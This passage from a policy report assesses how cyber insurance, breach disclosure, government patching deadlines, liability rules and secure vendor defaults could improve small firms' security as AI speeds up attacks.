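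A criminal can't usually see whether a firm has insurance, though they can see an unpatched server. A shift in attacks from covered firms to others also depends on attackers having too little time to try them all. AI loosens that limit. An attacker who can try every firm doesn't need to choose between them, so better defences at covered firms divert fewer attacks to the others. But the other firms face more attempts either way.

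### If AI speeds up patching

AI could also shorten defenders' delays, though Verizon's figures are too old to show this. If AI tools halved the time organisations take to patch, from 43 days to about 21, and attacks were spread evenly over the original 43 days, break-ins through unpatched flaws would halve. These flaws accounted for 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, so total breaches would fall by about 15%, more than in the starting case of the calculation above. In practice the gain would be smaller, because attackers who can build an exploit within hours will strike many victims in the first days.

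Some evidence suggests that defenders are keeping up. Howden Re found that language models seemed to be adding to the number of newly identified flaws in the first half of 2026, without a comparable rise in the number known to be under attack. Software makers may be fixing the flaws before criminals use them, but criminals may also need more than a few months to start using them, or researchers may need longer to notice the attacks.

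The evidence on fixing flaws is less encouraging. The Center for Internet Security argues that AI has made flaws easy to find while the capacity to deal with them has hardly grown. It points to programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, including one that the makers of cURL, a widely used data transfer tool, closed because of the backlog. And faster fixes would help only the customers who install them.

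For the smallest firms this is the main obstacle. In DSIT's survey, the person responsible for security at a micro business was usually the owner or a senior manager, and only 3% had someone in an IT role. Such a firm is unlikely to buy an AI patching tool or know what to do with its findings. Faster patching would help it mainly through software that updates itself or an outside IT company, which 44% of micro businesses already pay to look after their security.

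## Which changes would make the levers stronger or faster

Reform could fix some weaknesses of cyber insurance and disclosure laws. Most insurers rely on what clients say about their security, check it once a year, and exclude or cap the largest losses. Governments receive too few reports and publish little about which defences failed. Reform would do less for small firms that have nobody to install patches.

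### When insurers make their clients safer

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* draws on cases such as nuclear power, oil spills and car insurance to explain when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for a company that insures AI systems. Trout argues that insurance can help only where firms would otherwise take too little care. Cybersecurity meets this condition because outsiders bear much of the harm and a small firm may go bankrupt before paying for the damage. The table compares the cyber market with Trout's other main conditions.

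| What helps insurers reduce harm | Why it helps | Does the cyber market have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few, large clients | The insurer can afford to inspect each one | Only for the largest policies |
| Cover for catastrophes | The insurer can't wait for claims to reveal the risk | Partly, because low limits and exclusions are common |
| A danger that changes slowly | Investment in prevention stays useful | No |
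| No criminals who profit from the cover | Cover doesn't attract or enrich attackers | No |
| Clear and strict liability | Legal manoeuvres are a poor substitute for preventing harm | Mostly not |
| Specialist insurers, or insurers that their clients own | They know the industry and gain more from its safety | Some specialists, few client-owned insurers |
| Little competition | Rivals can't poach clients the insurer has made safer | No |

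American Nuclear Insurers meets most of these conditions. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases premiums partly on the results. Cyber insurance comes closest to meeting them when it covers large companies. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention, but the companies that buy these policies usually have the baseline controls already.

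The table is a guide with no pass mark. Trout notes that competition sometimes makes insurers try harder, and that the model needs more empirical testing.

### Verified controls and year-round underwriting

Insurers could read a client's security settings directly instead of asking about them. Google Cloud already lets customers send reports on their settings to Beazley, Chubb or Munich Re, which offer them cyber cover. Such a report can show whether multi-factor authentication is switched on, which a manager may get wrong on a form and an outside scan may miss. In Pain and Romanosky, two Coalition employees argue that insurers would offer better terms if they had this kind of proof.

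Verification would also make lying harder, so an insurer could offer bigger discounts without auditing more claims. But it wouldn't make the controls more profitable. In the earlier example, endpoint monitoring saved the firm at most $5,250 a year and cost $15,000. A report from one cloud provider also doesn't cover an old server in the firm's own office, where trailing-edge organisations are often weakest.

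Pain and Romanosky cite a study in which machine learning made insurers' assessments of small firms 18% better on average at separating high risks from low ones, and cut the time they took from two weeks to under a day. This would help insurers choose clients but would not by itself make those clients safer.

Under continuous underwriting, the insurer would scan clients all year instead of waiting for renewal, and the policy would set deadlines for patching serious flaws. The best evidence comes from a US study of car insurance that Trout cites. Drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer than others, and became 30% safer once monitored. A firm may take longer to improve than a driver, who can brake more gently the same day, because it may first need to find someone who can patch its server.

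US federal agencies now have three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that insurers may adopt this deadline as their benchmark, although it doesn't bind them.

The penalty for missing a patching deadline would have to be large to matter. If a firm has a 3% yearly chance of a claim and 31% of claims begin with an exploited flaw, doubling its retention for those claims from $50,000 to $100,000 would cost it an average of only $465 a year. Losing cover for them would cost it about $2,800 a year. But the median time to patch is 43 days, so withdrawing cover after 14 days would leave many firms uninsured for these claims without improving their defences.

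Insurers could monitor clients' networks and respond to alerts themselves, as At-Bay, Beazley and Coalition already do for an extra fee. A Sophos study found that organisations with outsourced monitoring made claims worth 97.5% less on average than those that ran endpoint tools themselves. Some of that gap probably reflects other differences between the firms, and Sophos sells this kind of service. Still, these services provide staff that small firms lack. Pain and Romanosky say that inconsistent regulation and worries about conflicts of interest may have slowed the growth of insurers' services in the United States.

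### Certificates and compulsory cover

An insurer can also save the cost of checking a small firm by accepting a certificate. British firms that pass Cyber Essentials automatically qualify for cyber liability insurance. Certified firms have a good claims record, though it is unclear how much of that is due to the certificate. The scheme's main weakness is that few firms take part, with a little over 50,000 of about 5.5 million private businesses signed up in 2025.

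Pain and Romanosky raise the possibility of making certification compulsory, as many governments already do for some suppliers. They would scale the requirements to a firm's size and offer small firms free or subsidised training. They also point out that common standards would make cyber insurance easier to price and enlarge its market, which would benefit the insurers' association that published their report.

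Compulsory insurance would be a more direct way to reach more firms. It would stop safer firms from leaving the market, and insurers would no longer fear that clients would drop their cover once their security improved. But Trout warns against a broad mandate that allows low limits and many exclusions. Under such a mandate, insurers would spread their effort over many small policies, and the largest companies would use their own captive insurers. The average French micro-enterprise pays €645 a year for cover. If 35% of that goes on expenses, the insurer has about €226 to sell the policy, run it and check the firm's security.

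Requiring every firm to buy cyber insurance could also increase ransom payments to criminals. Among Dutch victims who paid a ransom, insured ones paid about 2.8 times as much as comparable uninsured ones. If insurance caused that difference, covering every firm would raise the average ransom payment well above today's, unless the compulsory policy excluded ransoms.

Trout proposes a narrow insurance mandate for the leading AI developers, with high limits and no captive insurers. The same reasoning would favour compulsory cover for large cloud companies and IT service providers, whose failures can harm thousands of customers. They are few enough to inspect, and better security at one of them also protects customers that have no insurance. The obstacle is the supply of insurance. Trout doubts that insurers would willingly offer an AI developer much more than $500 million of catastrophe cover,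 and cloud companies might face a similar shortage.

### A public backstop

Governments could cover part of the losses from a cyber catastrophe, so that insurers could offer higher limits with fewer exclusions. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of September 2001, when affordable cover disappeared. Congress made insurers offer it and promised to share the largest losses. Insurers put more work into modelling the risk once they had to carry some of it.

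Cyber insurance has not had a comparable collapse. Trout puts insured losses at about $3 billion for NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack, and at $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike outage, and the market absorbed both. The case for a backstop rests on the risk of a much larger loss. Coalition estimated in 2023 that a once-in-250-years event would cost insurers $30 billion in the United States alone, almost twice the world's annual cyber premiums.

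The main objection to a government backstop is moral hazard. Trout cites the US oil spill fund as a bad design because it raises most of its money through a flat tax per barrel, so careful companies pay the same rate as careless ones. A backstop could avoid this by covering only clients with verified controls, but this condition would put little pressure on insurers if it applied only when they claimed. Suppose the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a threshold, and a fifth of the insurer's $100 million of such losses come from clients it never checked. It would recover $64 million instead of $80 million. If that happened once in 50 years, the missing $16 million would cost it an average of $320,000 a year, or $32 for each of 10,000 clients, which wouldn't pay for many checks. Requiring insurers to verify controls every year before they can join the scheme would put more pressure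 on them.

### Getting more out of disclosure

Some states still don't require firms to tell a regulator about a breach. Kesari estimates that requiring this prevents 10.67 identity theft reports per 100,000 people, or about 35,000 across the country. At $6,900 each, the benefit is about $243 million. Most of that is the value of victims' time, because Kesari assumes each victim spends 200 hours dealing with the theft. The benefit may come from helping victims rather than from better defences. Regulators also have limited capacity to investigate. California's new privacy agency has a budget of $10 million to enforce the state's entire privacy law.

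To improve security more directly, Kesari suggests excusing firms from some disclosure if they adopt particular controls. Most states already do this for encryption. Lawmakers would have to update the list of controls as attacks change. The bigger drawback is that people whose data leaked from an exempt firm might never find out.

Publishing the causes of breaches would help firms that were not attacked. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers covering failures of AI systems require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and cyber insurers could do the same. A firm waiting for a $350,000 payment has a strong reason to write down what went wrong, even if its lawyers object. The precedent is the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into guidance that helped to cut deaths sharply. Lessons from breaches would go out of date faster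 than medical ones because attackers adapt. Victims could also use the reports in lawsuits that the insurer has to pay for, so insurers would probably want legal protection for the reports first.

Insurance claims leave out attacks that a security control stopped. Trout and colleagues also propose a voluntary, anonymous database for AI incidents, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. A similar database for cyber incidents that included near misses could show both which defences work and which fail.

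A single reporting channel would save a victim from describing the same attack to several agencies, and would let analysts spot campaigns that cross sectors. Murphy and Stone mention a 2018 proposal for a national system that would reward firms for reporting by shielding them from government scrutiny. That might bring in more reports, but it would weaken whatever deterrence comes from the fear of investigation. A single channel would also do little to shorten the longest delays, which are in noticing attacks and issuing warnings. And it would collect reports of unfixed flaws in one place, making it a target for criminals and foreign governments.

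Some reformers want governments to investigate major cyber incidents the way they investigate air crashes. Air accident investigators publish the causes they find, while courts deal with blame separately. The United States tried a version of this with the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts. In 2024 the board blamed a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft partly on the company's "inadequate" security culture, a finding that a victim would be unlikely to volunteer. But the board had no power to compel evidence and published only three reports before the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. Investigations on this scale suit failures at companies with millions of customers, but can reveal little about how criminals get into small firms.

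### Ordering organisations to patch

Governments can also order organisations to protect themselves instead of relying on incentives. Since 2021 CISA has set deadlines for US federal civilian agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting. On 10 June 2026 it merged this order with an older one (CISA, 2026). Agencies now have three calendar days to fix the most dangerous flaws, disable the affected systems or take them off the internet. *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that the change is partly a response to attackers' use of AI.

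CISA's new patching deadlines for agencies depend on risk instead of a general severity score (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). Agencies consider whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the attack gives them. Depending on the answers, an agency has 3, 14 or 60 days to patch, or can wait for the next upgrade. The earlier deadlines for exploited flaws were mostly 14 to 21 days, according to a Taiwanese news report (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Sorting flaws by risk helps an organisation with limited staff see which ones can wait.

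No one knows how much the 2021 order sped up agencies' patching. Good public comparisons between agencies and similar organisations outside the order are scarce. SecurityWeek notes that the order required progress reports but didn't penalise agencies that missed deadlines. The available benchmark is for other organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in Verizon's latest data. State governments run much of the same software and aren't bound by the order, so researchers could use outside scans to compare how much each group's patching sped up after 2021. The 2026 deadlines are too new to judge, because agencies have 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to adopt them fully.

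The main objection is that the deadline may be unrealistic. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws and now works for the security company runZero, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them, according to CyberScoop. CISA already sets deadlines of a few days. In late October, it gave agencies until that Thursday to deal with exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

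Even perfect compliance would not protect the first victims. The median time to exploit has fallen from 840 days in 2018 to under two days, according to figures from Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding flaws, cited in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it* (Heaton, 2026).

The order covers few organisations directly. It doesn't apply to contractors, though agencies must review their contracts with those that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). CISA also urges all other organisations to adopt similar rules, Inside Privacy reports, but can't require them to.

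Cloud companies could spread its effect further. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by 7 December. When a provider patches a system shared by government and private customers, the private customers benefit too. They benefit less if the provider runs a separate system for the government.

### Minimum rules and liability

New York's financial regulator has enforced minimum security rules for banks, insurers and other firms it licenses since 2017. It tightened them in 2023, and since November 2025 it has required multi-factor authentication for almost everyone who logs in to the firms' systems. Each year a firm's top executive and its head of security must certify that it complied or admit that it didn't. This avoids the soft-market problem because a firm can't switch to a regulator with easier terms. But the wider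 authentication rule took two years to take full effect, and the smallest firms are exempt from many of the requirements. Convincing studies of whether the rules reduced breaches are hard to find.

Murphy and Stone would set a legal minimum for security for firms in general and let people sue a firm that loses their data after falling short of it. The government could then raise the standard over time. A clear standard would also help meet one of Trout's conditions for insurance, because a firm below it would gain less from hiding what went wrong. Murphy and Stone concede that small firms may not know about the risk of being sued, or may not care enough to change. They propose subsidised security audits for these firms, which would still need someone to fix the problems the audits found.

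Liability for software makers would put pressure on companies that can fix a flaw for all their customers at once. A revised EU directive that treats software as a product, and so makes its maker liable for defects, is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, for harm such as injury or lost personal data, so a factory that loses a week's production to a software flaw can't use it to recover the money. Liability would probably discourage people from writing free software, and the directive exempts free software that people develop outside a business.

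### Secure defaults

A secure default is a protection that the vendor switches on for everyone, so a small firm gets it without making any decision. In 2019 Microsoft began requiring multi-factor authentication by default for new business customers. It said in 2022 that organisations with these defaults had 80% less account compromise than its customers as a whole. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this figure, and new customers may differ from old ones in size or appeal to criminals. But most of these firms didn't choose the control, so how careful they are explains less of the difference than it does in comparisons of insured firms.

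The formula for insurers' reach and adoption also applies when a vendor turns a protection on by default. Suppose 60% of firms use a product, half of them have the protection off, and four in five of those keep it once the vendor turns it on. If the protection halves those firms' risk, the average chance that an attack succeeds falls by 12% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5). That is slightly more than the 10% in the starting case for insurance, and the vendor wouldn't have to wait for a renewal or a new law. The reduction would be smaller if attackers could get in another way, such as by stealing login tokens.

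Automatic updates work in the same way. Murphy and Stone say that cloud software gets fixes much faster than software that firms run themselves, because the vendor installs them. But a vendor's mistake also reaches everyone at once, as CrowdStrike's did. Vendors may also hesitate to change settings that old equipment depends on, and defaults can't help a firm whose software no longer gets updates. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products sold in the EU to have secure default settings from December 2027, but most of the software that trailing-edge organisations use is already installed.

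Insurers could also pay for safer software. Pain and Romanosky suggest that they use some of their premiums to reward people who find flaws in widely used programs, including free ones whose makers can't afford to offer rewards. Uninsured firms and insurers that didn't contribute would benefit too, so the industry would probably have to fund the scheme together. The money might now do more good paying people to fix flaws, since AI has made finding them much easier.

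### What the indirect levers still do better

Direct rules need people to enforce them. Inspecting each of Britain's roughly 5.5 million private businesses once every three years would take more than 7,000 inspectors, each doing one inspection per working day. Insurers don't inspect most of their clients either, but they already pay for scans and forms out of premiums, and disclosure laws require firms to report their own failures.

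Insurers can also change their demands without new legislation. They began to insist on multi-factor authentication during the ransomware surge of 2020 to 2022, while CIRCIA, which became law in 2022, still has no final rule. But insurers can relax their terms just as freely when competition returns, so insurance is better used alongside minimum rules than alone.

Insurance also pays for recovery, which none of the direct rules do. In American, Canadian and British claims data that Pain and Romanosky cite, payouts covered close to 70% of small and medium-sized firms' average incident costs. Much of the money goes to lawyers, investigators and other specialists, whom a small firm would struggle to find in the middle of an attack. Police don't usually help victims restore their systems.

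Insurers have also sometimes helped bring in direct rules. American car insurers developed crash tests before the government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Cyber insurers could use their claims data to press software makers and governments for secure defaults, which would protect even the small clients that insurers can't afford to inspect.
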